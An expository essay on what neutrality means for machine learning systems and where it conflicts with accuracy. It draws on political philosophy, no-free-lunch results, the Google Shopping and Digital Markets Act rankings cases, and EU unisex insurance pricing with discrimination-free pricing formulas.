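# Neutrality in machine learning systems and its conflicts with accuracy, efficiency and safety

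## What it means for a learning system to be neutral

Machine learning systems work out their own rules from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Banks use these systems to decide on loans, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and search engines use them to order results. People often want them to be neutral, so that an insurer charges men and women the same prices, for example, or a chatbot doesn't take sides in an election. But developers optimize each system for a different goal, such as predicting correctly, earning clicks or pleasing the user. Whether neutrality conflicts with that goal, and how much achieving one reduces the other, depends on how the system learns and on what "neutral" means.

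### How a system learns

A bank might want to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has records of past borrowers, and each record is an example made up of facts about a person (income, credit history, years in the job) and a label, "repaid" or "did not repay". A learning algorithm uses these examples to produce a rule for guessing, from the facts about a new applicant, whether that person will repay.

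Many rules are possible, so the developer needs a way to score them. A loss function assigns a penalty to each combination of guess and outcome. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the share of mistakes. The algorithm searches a family of rules for the one with the lowest average loss. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), a textbook on automated decisions about people, calls the expected loss over a whole population the risk, and treats learning as the attempt to make it small. The population matters because a rule that had only memorised past borrowers would be useless for new ones. More generally, the objective is the quantity that training tries to lower, such as a loss, or raise, such as a reward or a count of clicks.

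If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best rule approves everyone whose chance of repaying, given what the bank knows, is above one half. Barocas and colleagues point out that this threshold moves when the costs differ. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank nine times as much as turning away a good customer. For an applicant who repays with probability p, approval then has an expected cost of 9(1 − p) and refusal has an expected cost of p, so approval costs less only when p is above 0.9. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying would be approved if the costs were equal but is refused here, even though the applicant and the data are the same.

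### Neutral towards what, and in what sense

A learning system can be neutral towards values, groups or outcomes. A civics teacher who sets out the arguments about assisted dying without hinting at her own opinion is neutral towards values, as is a chatbot that does not push a party. An examiner who marks scripts with the candidates' names covered is trying to be neutral towards groups. The equivalent among learning systems is a lender's model that disregards sex or race, which researchers call sensitive attributes. We expect a referee, who earns the same fee whichever side wins, to be neutral towards outcomes. A software agent is neutral in this sense if it is indifferent to whether its operator switches it off.

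Even with the target settled, "neutral" has several senses, which political philosophers distinguished in debates about the state. John Rawls, the American theorist of justice, belongs to a tradition of liberals who want the state to be neutral among conceptions of the good life. According to a review essay on his work, *Political Liberalism*, these liberals agree that the justification for principles of justice should not depend on any one such conception. This requirement applies to the reasons for a policy, so a policy can meet it and still leave some people much worse placed than others.

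*Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) gives the most precise definitions. A state breaches neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy in order to make some way of life more or less successful. It breaches neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for the policy includes a judgement about that way of life's worth. Both concern intent, but a policy can breach the first without the second. For example, a bank that sets out to lend more to graduates because they stay with a bank for longer aims to favour them without thinking they are better people. Neutrality of effect does not depend on motives. A state breaches it if its policy makes one way of life more successful, relative to some baseline, and nothing offsets this for rival ways of life.

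Patten thinks neither intent nor effect is enough on its own to define neutrality. A government might establish an official church purely to strengthen its own authority, with no opinion about whether the religion is true. It would pass a test of intent, yet most people would regard an official church as a prime example of a state taking sides. A test of effect is too strict, because almost every policy fails it. Even basic liberties make life harder for dull and unpopular creeds, because their members are free to leave. Dai and Xiao (2025) report in *Embracing Contradiction* that Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible and attempts to restore it were futile.

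Patten's own proposal is neutrality of treatment, which compares the state's inputs, not the outcomes. Suppose a town opens a field to any team that signs up. Many residents play softball, but too few want to play cricket to form a team of eleven. The town has treated both groups alike, even though only the softball players get to play. A lender that applies one approval threshold to every applicant is neutral in the same way, though it may approve two groups at very different rates.

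Joseph Raz, another philosopher of liberalism, was more sceptical. As Iwasa (2010) explains in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Raz considers a person fully neutral only if she helps or hinders both parties equally and does so because the effect is equal. If the equal effect is accidental, he calls it "by-product neutrality". In an example he borrows from Alan Montefiore, two children quarrel and each appeals to their father. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. For Raz this shows that acting neutrally can be unfair.

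Raz also doubted that anyone can say what counts as not helping. Uruguay had no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia when those two were at war. Suppose it could have sold a commodity that only one of them lacked. Depending on the baseline, either selling the commodity or withholding it would have broken neutrality. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the warring parties' expectations settle the baseline, and that Uruguay hindered neither country because neither had counted on its supplies. Iwasa answers that reasonable expectations vary with what people assume. Developers of a lending model face the same difficulty when they are asked to make its effects neutral. The baseline could be last year's approvals, each group's share of the applicants, or what would have happened without the model, and a change that looks neutral against one baseline will look like favouritism against another.

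In Iwasa's example, one citizen wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6, so the state can provide 1, which is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. This rules out exact neutrality of effect in most large populations, at least on a single scale. The state can still get closer to neutrality, and Dai and Xiao note that Raz allowed that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

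People's preferred sense of neutrality often depends on their interests. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, observe that people who gain from unequal outcomes often argue for equal treatment, while people who gain from unequal treatment often argue for equal outcomes.

### Why every learner needs a bias

No learning system can be neutral about cases it has not seen, because it has to guess about them and the examples alone never settle the guess. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used the word "bias" for whatever leads a learner to choose between rules that fit the examples equally well, and he argued that a learner without bias could not generalise. This is now usually called inductive bias, and it has nothing to do with politics.

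*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the point with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the learner has seen six kinds, all labeled not tasty, and only the two hot, bright kinds remain. Four of the 256 rules are consistent with those six labels.

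| Surviving rule | Hot, bright, no smell | Hot, bright, smelly | Mistakes if the learner guesses "not tasty" twice | Mistakes if it guesses "tasty" twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tasty | not tasty | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | not tasty | tasty | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | tasty | not tasty | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | tasty | tasty | 2 | 0 |

For each untried bowl, two surviving rules predict "tasty" and two predict "not tasty". A learner with no preference among rules can therefore only guess at random about the seventh bowl, even after six bad bowls in a row. Tasting the seventh would not help it predict the eighth, because two rules would survive, one predicting "tasty" and the other "not tasty".

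The learner can make a prediction if it has a preference for rules that depend on at most one feature and considers no others. There are eight such rules: "always tasty", "never tasty", and six others such as "tasty when hot". Only "never tasty" fits the six bowls, so the learner predicts that the last two will not be tasty either. But if oatmeal is tasty when it is both hot and bright, the learner will be wrong about both bowls, because its preference excluded the true rule before the first bowl.

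David Wolpert proved the general version, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s. If every possible labeling of the cases is equally likely, and algorithms are scored only on cases outside their training examples, then every algorithm has an expected error of exactly one half. This holds for the plain right-or-wrong loss, but not necessarily for others. In his later essay *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that for any two algorithms, there must therefore be as many targets, weighted by performance, on which the first loses to the second as targets on which it wins.

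Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue, I think successfully, that this result doesn't prove all learning is arbitrary, because it depends on the equal weighting.

Counting every possible world equally assumes that the seen cases carry no information about the unseen ones, and therefore that learning is impossible. So having no preference among rules, which looks like the most neutral position, rests on a very strong assumption about the world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues empirically that the problems people care about share much structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit it well. Many standard methods also make their bias explicit. The developer specifies a family of rules, the algorithm looks for the best one in it, and the method is justified relative to the chosen family.

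A learner needs an inductive bias, a preference among rules, to predict anything at all, but that doesn't excuse favouring one group of people over another. Favouring a group is a pattern in how a rule treats people, and no theorem shows that learning requires it. A preference among rules can still lead to a rule that treats groups differently. The body mass index, for example, divides a person's weight by the square of their height. Barocas and colleagues note that it tends to overstate tall people's health risk because of the way the formula scales. The error comes entirely from the formula's shape, since nothing in it refers to tall people as a group.

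### The constraint and its price

A demand for neutrality becomes something a developer can train for once it has a number attached. Write L(f) for the average loss of a rule f, and D(f) for how strongly its results depend on the thing it should be neutral towards. For a lender, D could be the gap between two groups' approval rates, which is zero under what researchers call statistical parity. The developer's problem is then:

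minimise L(f) over all available rules f, subject to D(f) ≤ ε

The condition on the right is a neutrality constraint, and ε is the slack it allows. Patten, writing about the state, defends neutrality as a weighty reason that is sometimes outweighed by others. This resembles allowing some slack, or adding a penalty for dependence that is weighed against the original loss. Critics usually treat neutrality as a flat prohibition, which would mean setting ε to zero.

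A constraint can never improve the best result on the same data and measure of loss, because every rule that satisfies the constraint was already available without it. Suppose a bank has three candidate rules. The first errs on 8% of applicants and has an approval gap of 20 percentage points. The second errs on 10%, with a gap of 5 points, and the third errs on 15%, with no gap. With no limit on the gap, the bank picks the first rule to minimize errors. If the gap can be at most 5 points, it picks the second, and its error rate is 2 percentage points higher than with no limit. If no gap is allowed, it picks the third, and its error rate is 7 points higher than with no limit.

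That difference is the loss added by requiring neutrality, which equals the loss of the best rule that meets the constraint minus the loss of the best rule without it. The added loss is zero whenever a best unconstrained rule already meets the constraint, as the bank's first rule would if the permitted gap were 20 points. Dai and Xiao similarly define a trade-off between two measures as a case where capping one lowers the best attainable value of the other.

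They also cite a study in which a fairness constraint raised accuracy. This is compatible with the argument above, which holds only when the data and the measure stay the same. A rule that fits past borrowers closely may rely on quirks in their records that new borrowers do not share, and a constraint can happen to block those quirks. The algorithm may also have failed to find the best rule when it was trained without the constraint. A gain in accuracy from a constraint is therefore a reason to re-examine the data or the training.

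### Whether accuracy is the neutral starting point

The definition measures how much accuracy is lost relative to the best unconstrained rule, which makes accuracy look like the default and neutrality like an added burden. On one view, this is appropriate. A loss function that counts mistakes counts them equally for everyone and doesn't mention sex, race or party. Whoever adds a constraint has to name a group, choose a measure of dependence and set the slack, and each of these choices involves values.

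In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) describe a related but looser view, that technology is neutral because people can use it for good or bad. They concede that hardly anyone defends this idea outright in print, but they find it in familiar remarks, such as that critics of a system should blame whoever fed it bad data, or that social effects lie outside a researcher's expertise.

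The rival view is that the objective reflects values even before anyone adds a constraint. The bank's choice between a threshold of 0.5 and one of 0.9 was already a judgement about whose losses matter. Kloumann and Tygert go further, arguing that people's values differ too much for any single number to represent them all, though they exempt simple jobs such as steering a robot vacuum cleaner.

Birhane and colleagues took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences by hand for the values that the papers present as desirable. They identified 59. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89% and efficiency in 84%, while none mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. About 68% did not mention any societal need, and 98% did not mention possible negative effects. The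 share of papers with authors from companies rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019.

These figures are good evidence of what influential researchers thought worth writing down. The annotators agreed closely on which values dominated, but only moderately on the values in each paper. The sample was deliberately limited to famous papers, the newest from 2019. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) covers a wider range of work, but it uses only abstracts and labels them automatically. Birhane and colleagues had found that the kind of automated labelling they tried missed values that a human reader would catch. Their larger claim, that the field defines performance and efficiency in ways that concentrate power, rests on their interpretation of the texts. The method described in a paper may be harmless even if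 the paper emphasizes accuracy and never mentions justice.

A defender of accuracy can grant that choosing a target and deciding how much weight to give each kind of error are value judgements, and still hold that once the bank has made them, the most accurate rule adds no further preference. The remaining dispute is over how much those judgements matter. If reasonable targets and error weights all select roughly the same people for the loan, the job or the treatment, accuracy is a serviceable default. But if a different target would select different people, with equally accurate predictions and no constraint in force, the developer took a side by choosing what to predict.

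## Google Search and the demand for neutral ranking

Search engine operators usually say they aim for relevance, which sounds like a target that favours nobody. When members of the US Congress accused Google of political bias in 2018, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answered that the company delivered results neutrally and that giving users the most relevant information was its "true north". Critics had been saying for years that Google did not keep to that target, and some philosophers and lawyers doubt that any search engine could.

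### Foundem and the Google Shopping case

Adam and Shivaun Raff started Foundem, a British price comparison site, in 2005. On 26 June 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and Foundem dropped from the top three results to a rank in the 70s. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, the philosopher Phillips-Brown (2024) doubts that the site had got worse, since Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it near the top. Foundem never recovered from losing Google's traffic. In response, the Raffs started a movement for "search neutrality", the principle that a search engine should have no editorial policy except to base its results on relevance alone.

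In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price comparison service, now called Google Shopping. According to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), Google entered the price comparison market in 2004 and did poorly at first. Google's staff wrote in a 2006 internal document that the service, then called Froogle, "simply doesn't work". From 2008 Google showed the service at or near the top of its search results. It ranked rival services with its general algorithms, which included criteria that pushed them down, but exempted its own service. On average, even the best-placed rival appeared only on page four.

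The European Commission found that the ten results on the first page get about 95% of the clicks on ordinary results, while the first result on page two gets about 1%. Moving the top result to third place roughly halves its clicks, so position itself affects clicks, not only the quality of the page. Traffic to certain rival sites suddenly fell by 85% in the UK and by up to 92% in Germany, while traffic to Google's own service grew 45-fold in the UK.

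This is strong evidence that a ranking can determine whether a business succeeds or fails. It doesn't show why Google demoted Foundem in 2006, because the conduct the Commission punished began a year and a half later, in January 2008.

Google and its parent company, Alphabet, challenged the decision in the EU's courts and lost on most points. In November 2021, the General Court upheld the fine but annulled the finding of abuse in the separate market for general search, where the Commission had not proved even a potential effect on competition. The Court of Justice dismissed the remaining appeal in September 2024. *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) states that a dominant company does not, as a general rule, break competition law by treating its own products better than its competitors' products, but that Google's conduct was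 illegal because of the particular market and circumstances.

### Neutrality relative to an aim

To work out what neutrality would require of Google, Phillips-Brown starts with cases outside computing. In one, the law requires a government agency to distribute vaccines so as to save the most lives, but the agency withholds them from provinces that a rival party governs. In another, a teacher who grades class participation from memory unknowingly gives higher marks to students whose parents donate to the university. In each case, something outside the aim of the practice affects the result. Phillips-Brown therefore counts an algorithmic system as neutral only if external values, meaning values outside its aim, do not influence its results. For a search engine that aims at relevance, every other value is external, including its owner's profits and its engineers' politics.

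The teacher doesn't intend to favour anyone, so this definition covers more than deliberate favouritism. It requires much less than neutrality of effect, because it concerns what shapes the results, not whom they help. It is also purely descriptive. Phillips-Brown thinks a non-neutral system can be fair, and that a neutral one, if it could exist, might be unfair.

### Why relevance cannot settle every ranking

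Phillips-Brown argues that relevance has several dimensions, including how informative a page is about the subject, how popular its topics are, and how similar they are to the thing searched for. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form, and also covers forest fires and Hurricane Hortense of 1984, which killed few people. Another page explains only briefly how hurricanes form, and also covers tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first page is more informative about hurricanes, but the second covers a much more discussed hurricane and a kind of disaster more similar to hurricanes.

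A developer has to weight these dimensions to rank one page above the other. For example, the first page might score 9 out of 10 for information and 2 for popularity, while the second scores 4 and 8. The second page ranks higher, by 12 to 11, if both dimensions count equally, but the first ranks higher, by 20 to 16, if information counts double.

Phillips-Brown's next premise is that no weighting is privileged, meaning that nothing in the idea of relevance makes one set of weights correct. He concludes that neither page is more relevant overall and that they are not equally relevant either, which makes them incomparable. The search engine must still put one of them first. Its developers cannot work out the weights from relevance, so something else has to settle the order, and by his definition the engine is then not neutral. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the aim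 does not determine what the system should do.

He acknowledges that the argument parallels an older one about science. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, not on the aim of finding the truth. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

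Rudner's point applies almost unchanged to systems that sort people into categories. Phillips-Brown imagines one that rates a foster child's risk of abuse on returning to their family as low, medium or high. A child with a 20% risk counts as high-risk if the threshold is 10%, but not if it is 21% or 50%, and the developer can't work out where to set it from the aim of categorising risk. The developer could report the 20% and let a caseworker set the threshold. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey similarly replied to Rudner that scientists should only assign probabilities and let others decide how to act on them. A search engine's developers can't leave the choice to others so easily, because users want a list in some order.

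The same difficulty arises when a system has more than one aim. A court may want a single score for deciding whom to detain before trial, based on both the chance that a defendant will commit a crime and the chance that they will miss a court date. If one defendant is slightly more likely to commit a crime and another is slightly more likely to miss court, the two aims rank them differently, and neither determines how much weight the other should get. Phillips-Brown thinks neutrality is impossible for many, if not most, of the algorithmic systems that affect people's lives.

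### Purposes, lotteries and comparability

Phillips-Brown agrees that relevance depends on the searcher's purpose, and he grants that some purposes fix the weights completely, but others do not. A priest once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. If the priest had typed his question into a search engine, the most relevant pages would have been about Sutton's character and motives. For someone with Sutton's interests, they would have been about profits and the risk of prison. But a person who is just exploring, and wants to learn something about hurricanes with no particular aspect in mind, has a purpose that fits many weightings.

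Even one such search makes perfect neutrality impossible. How far a search engine must fall short depends on how common exploratory searches are. Phillips-Brown suspects that many searches are partly exploratory but gives no figures.

A company might instead use clicks to set the weights, much as social media feeds rank posts by predicted engagement. But in the Commission's experiments, clicks depended heavily on a page's existing position, so this method would favor pages that already rank high. The company could correct for position, but clicks would still measure what people choose to open, which is not always relevant to their question.

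Random choice looks more promising, since drawing lots is a familiar way to avoid taking sides. In Phillips-Brown's example, two Democrats and four Republicans are running for president, and a newspaper can interview only one of them. It could draw from all six names, or it could first draw a party and then a name from that party's candidates.

| How the newspaper draws | Chance for each Democrat | Chance for each Republican | Chance that a Democrat is chosen | Chance that a Republican is chosen |
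|---|---|---|---|---|
| From all six names | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Party first, then name | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first draw is neutral between candidates, but the winner is twice as likely to be a Republican as a Democrat. The second is neutral between parties, but each Democrat has twice the chance of each Republican. No draw can be neutral in both ways, because the parties have different numbers of candidates. A search engine would face the same choice if six newspapers had each interviewed one candidate and the six pages were incomparable in relevance. Being neutral between pages wouldn't help much, since a newspaper could split its interview across three pages and get three chances.

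So relevance doesn't determine which lottery a developer should use. It is less clear that a *value* must determine the choice. A developer who put incomparable pages in alphabetical order, without considering who benefited, would be using something other than relevance, but it would be odd to call the alphabet a value. Phillips-Brown's conclusion is safest if "value" covers anything outside the aim that affects the order. On that reading, neutrality is a very strict standard, and failing to meet it is not always a cause for concern.

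Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl pose a deeper challenge in *The Case for Comparability* (2023), where they deny that anything is incomparable in this way. They argue that all comparative expressions obey one principle. Applied to relevance, it means that for any two pages with some degree of relevance, one is at least as relevant as the other. They argue that we need this principle to explain why certain everyday inferences are valid, and that denying it has absurd consequences. Phillips-Brown cites them as opponents but does not answer them. He assumes that having several dimensions sometimes leads to incomparability, and says that defending this would go well beyond his paper.

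If Dorr and his colleagues are right, the two hurricane pages have a correct order unless they tie exactly, and a search engine could in principle follow it. Neutrality would then not be inherently impossible, except in exact ties. This would be little help to a developer, however. Someone who believes in comparability still has to explain why the two pages seem so hard to rank, and a common explanation is that words like "relevant" are vague, so nobody can tell exactly where their boundaries lie. On that explanation, the developer would have to choose weights without knowing which were correct, and an engine that ranked every pair correctly would have done so by luck.

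### Overriding relevance and supplementing it

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to incomparable pages. Pages about the basketball player LeBron James are more relevant to a search for his name than a philosopher's professional website under any weighting. Phillips-Brown therefore distinguishes two roles for outside values. They *override* relevance when they cause a search engine to rank a less relevant page above a more relevant one, and they *supplement* it when they settle the order of incomparable pages. On his account, search engines can always avoid overriding relevance, but they have to supplement it.

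This gives him an answer to the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who argued in 2014 that accusing a search algorithm of bias presupposes an unbiased judgement of relevance, and that no such judgement is available. An unbiased judgement is available when one page is plainly more relevant than another. People can still object to how incomparable pages are ordered if the order is settled by a value such as profit for the search engine's owner.

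Phillips-Brown treats Google Shopping as a case of overriding, but the judges reasoned slightly differently. As the Court of Justice of the European Union explained after the 2021 judgment, the General Court found that Google treated results differently depending on where they came from. Results from rival services could never get the same position or display, even if they were more relevant. Under this rule, profit overrides relevance whenever a rival has the better result, and the finding doesn't depend on how often that happened.

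A search engine can also be right to override relevance. Images of child abuse are relevant, in the ordinary sense, to a person who searches for them. A search engine that refuses to show them makes its results less relevant to that person in order to protect children. Phillips-Brown counts this as a breach of neutrality, and presumably a good one.

Searches about suicide are harder to classify. For some searchers, pages that discuss methods and pages that try to dissuade the reader are incomparable in relevance. An operator who puts the dissuading pages first then supplements relevance with the value of preserving life. Phillips-Brown compares this to a grocer who puts healthy cereals at eye level, since the other options are still available. But for a person looking only for methods, the dissuading pages are less relevant, so the same ranking overrides relevance. A student, a grieving parent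 and someone in danger may all type the same word, and the operator may have no way to tell them apart. Putting help first matters most for the person in danger, but the ranking may also depart furthest from relevance for that person.

An operator could avoid being called non-neutral by adding child protection or the preservation of life to its stated aim. Google could likewise declare that it aims at both relevance and profit, and promoting its own shopping service would then no longer serve an outside value. Phillips-Brown's definition takes a system's aim as given, though he notes that the choice of aim can itself favour some groups or ways of life over others. His account is therefore strongest against a company that has publicly committed to an aim, as Pichai did for Google before Congress.

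### A narrower demand

Phillips-Brown uses the term "global neutrality" for freedom from every outside value. The Raffs demanded this of Google Search and Pichai claimed it, but Phillips-Brown's argument implies that Google Search could not have it. Local neutrality excludes only one kind of outside value. A search engine is locally neutral about politics if political values play no role in its rankings, and locally neutral about money if its owner's financial interests play no role. Both are possible because other considerations can decide the order of incomparable pages.

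People can have a fair complaint about a ranking even when it is locally neutral. Suppose engineers with no political motive give popularity a lot of weight. The pages of a little-known party then rank low, which helps to keep the party little known. Phillips-Brown thinks this party has grounds to object, because the engineers could have given popularity less weight and been just as faithful to relevance. A party whose pages are less relevant under every weighting has no such grounds. A heavy weight on popularity can likewise hurt small businesses such as Foundem, even if Google never considers its own profits. Phillips-Brown suspects that every weighting gives some political side an advantage, but leaves that for others to establish.

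The legal scholar James Grimmelmann had already examined eight versions of search neutrality in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010) and found none of them usable as a basis for regulation. Much of his concern was for the people searching. Phillips-Brown quotes his discussion of searches for the word "jew", over which critics had attacked Google both for showing antisemitic sites to American users and for not showing them to German users. Grimmelmann calls helping users find what they want a "profound social good", and thinks that telling them what they should see seriously intrudes on their autonomy. Phillips-Brown agrees that hiding such sites from people who want them is not neutral. He thinks the real dispute is whether social justice should override relevance at some cost to autonomy, and he does not try to resolve it.

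Grimmelmann's argument from autonomy is a good reason to stop regulators from choosing ranking weights. It is weaker against a rule that only forbids a search engine to favour its owner's services, because a company that demotes rival shopping sites to page four also interferes with the choices of users who would prefer them. Such a rule does not require a perfect measure of relevance either. In the Shopping case, the judges could compare how Google treated its own results with how it treated everyone else's.

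The EU has since written this narrower demand into its Digital Markets Act, which bars large platforms that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers" from ranking their own services more favourably than competitors' similar services. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule and €430 million over its app store, as the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports. The ranking decision, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), extends beyond shopping to flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games.

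PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* reports that the Commission treated "ranking" as covering every form of relative prominence, including pictures and interactive features, and did not have to show that Google's conduct harmed anyone. Google can comply by giving similar services the same prominence or by removing the extra prominence of its own.

Removing Google's preferential treatment of its own services could make the results less useful. Google had already removed some links to its services from its European search results, a small loss to people who liked using them. Showing more rivals could equally help users who prefer a different service. Because the Commission had no duty to investigate effects, a finding of unequal treatment does not establish how much the rule reduces or restores relevance.

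Google had 60 days to comply, until about 21 September 2026 by PPC Land's count. In July the European Commission described the changes Google was testing for free shopping, hotel and flight results as substantial progress. The Commission has also issued separate orders, set out in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), requiring Google to share search data with rival search engines and give rival AI services equal access to Android. Google said on 29 September that it had appealed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Price comparison companies have won hundreds of millions from Google, and Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026) reports that the July fine could help them claim more.

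In July the Commission and Google were still discussing how the rule should apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, in which a model writes an answer to the query. Phillips-Brown notes that his argument also covers such search engines. A written answer has less room than a list of links, so developers must decide what to leave out as well as what to put first.

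## Insurance prices that must ignore sex

Insurers have a more precise objective than search engines. They want to predict what each customer's claims will cost, and they can later compare the prediction with the claims. Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the European Union have not been allowed to charge men and women different prices.

### The Test-Achats ruling

A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from using sex to set different premiums or benefits for individuals in new contracts. However, it let member states opt out where sex was a "determining factor" in the risk and reliable statistics supported the difference. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance. The consumer association Test-Achats and two men challenged the Belgian law. According to *Injustice by Generalization*, the men paid more for life insurance than women of the same age.

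The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, doubted that men and women were in comparable situations, because their risks can differ. The judges replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the law. The directive's purpose was unisex pricing, so it was already based on the premise that men and women were comparable, and an exemption with no end date worked against that purpose. *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, therefore struck down the exemption.

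The Court held only that a law meant to abolish sex-based premiums could not permit them forever. It didn't deny that men and women have different risks. Someone who favours such premiums can therefore accept the Court's reasoning and still think the legislators chose the wrong aim.

Insurance Age's *Insurance industry dismayed by ECJ ruling* quotes Maggie Craig of the Association of British Insurers (ABI) as saying that using sex where it is relevant gives men and women "a more accurate price". In The Independent, Simon Douglas of AA Insurance called pricing by risk "by definition fair" but incompatible with gender equality. ABI (2010) had already warned that consumers would ultimately bear the costs of a ban on pricing by sex.

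A sex-based price is accurate only about the average member of a group, so a careful young man still pays for the accidents of careless ones. In *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) describe the opposing principle that nobody should be treated differently because they belong to a group. Taken literally, this would also rule out pricing by age or postcode, so opponents of sex-based pricing need a further reason to single out sex. One possible reason is that people can't control their sex.

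### Premiums after the ban

The British government had forecast that young women's car premiums could rise by up to 25% a year, while men's could fall by 10%. But Newcastle University (2016) cites early figures from the comparison site GoCompare, which studied 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013. Premiums fell by £146 overall, and only women aged 17 to 20 paid more, by £9. A unisex rule mainly moves costs between customers, so something else probably caused the general fall.

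The gap between men's and women's premiums did not close. Ledger Insights reports figures from another comparison site, Confused.com, showing that British men paid £27 more on average just after the change, £51 more two years later and £101 more two years after that. The Guardian's *How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality* (2017) described a fourfold rise in men's premiums, but the Confused.com figures suggest that it was the gap that had grown almost fourfold. *Car insurance still pricier for men in spite of EU rules* (Reynard, 2019) reports a gap of up to £180.

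These gaps could exist even if insurers followed the rule, because men and women differ in other ways that affect the price. In the German data that Aseervatham and colleagues studied, men's cars averaged 84 kilowatts of engine power and women's 68. HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019) concluded that final prices can't show whether the rule worked, because insurers had meanwhile found new ways to measure risk. It found little data on the rule's effects and relied mostly on interviews, which indicated that British insurers were very unlikely to be using sex to price policies.

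The ban's effect on overall prices is also uncertain. *Gender in insurance market* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, finds that unisex prices are likely to be higher than the average of the sex-based prices they replace. Possible reasons include the cost of repricing and insurers' uncertainty about who will buy at the new prices. HM Treasury reports that British premiums later stabilised and that the ban caused no significant ongoing costs for the industry.

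### Why deleting sex leaves it in the price

The obvious way to comply is to delete sex from the data before training the model. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness", or blindness. It fails when a permitted fact is a proxy for sex, meaning that it partly predicts sex.

*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens by comparing three prices. Let Y be the cost of a customer's claims, D the sensitive attribute, and X everything else the insurer knows and may use.

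The best-estimate price is the average cost among customers who share both X and D:

E[Y | X, D]

It has the lowest expected squared error of any price based on these facts, but it openly charges people according to D.

The unaware price, E[Y | X], is the average cost among customers who share X. It doesn't use D as an input, but it can be rewritten as:

E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, D = d] × P(d | X), summed over the groups d

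P(d | X) is the share of group d among customers with the same X. The unaware price is therefore an average of the groups' prices, weighted by how likely the customer is to belong to each group. This weighting occurs even if the insurer has never recorded D and nobody intends it.

The discrimination-free price replaces those shifting weights with fixed ones, P*(d), which are the same for every customer:

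h(X) = Σ E[Y | X, D = d] × P*(d)

The simplest choice is each group's share of all customers.

Suppose Group A's members cost 200 each and Group B's cost 100, whatever they drive. The groups are the same size, but Group A makes up 80% of large-car drivers and 20% of other drivers. The unaware price for a large car is then 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180, and for any other car it is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. The discrimination-free price is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 for everyone.

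| Customer | Share of customers | Best-estimate price | Unaware price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, large car | 40% | 200 | 180 | 150 |
| Group B, large car | 10% | 100 | 180 | 150 |
| Group A, other car | 10% | 200 | 120 | 150 |
| Group B, other car | 40% | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Mean squared error around true expected cost | | 0 | 1,600 | 2,500 |

The unaware price is wrong by 20 for 80% of customers and by 80 for the other 20%, so its mean squared error is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 6,400 = 1,600. The discrimination-free price is wrong by 50 for everyone, so its mean squared error is 2,500. The best estimate has no error, so these figures measure the accuracy lost to neutrality.

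Car size has no effect on costs here, yet under the unaware price large-car drivers pay 60 more than small-car drivers. Group A pays 168 on average and Group B pays 132, so more than a third of the original gap of 100 remains. Group B's large-car drivers fare worst, paying 180 although they cost 100, because most large-car drivers are in Group A. The unaware price is more accurate than the discrimination-free price only because it uses car size as a partial proxy for group.

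A discrimination-free price can still give the two groups different average premiums. If large cars really did add 40 to anyone's costs, the discrimination-free prices would be 190 for large cars and 150 for others. Group A would pay 182 on average and Group B 158, because Group A drives more large cars.

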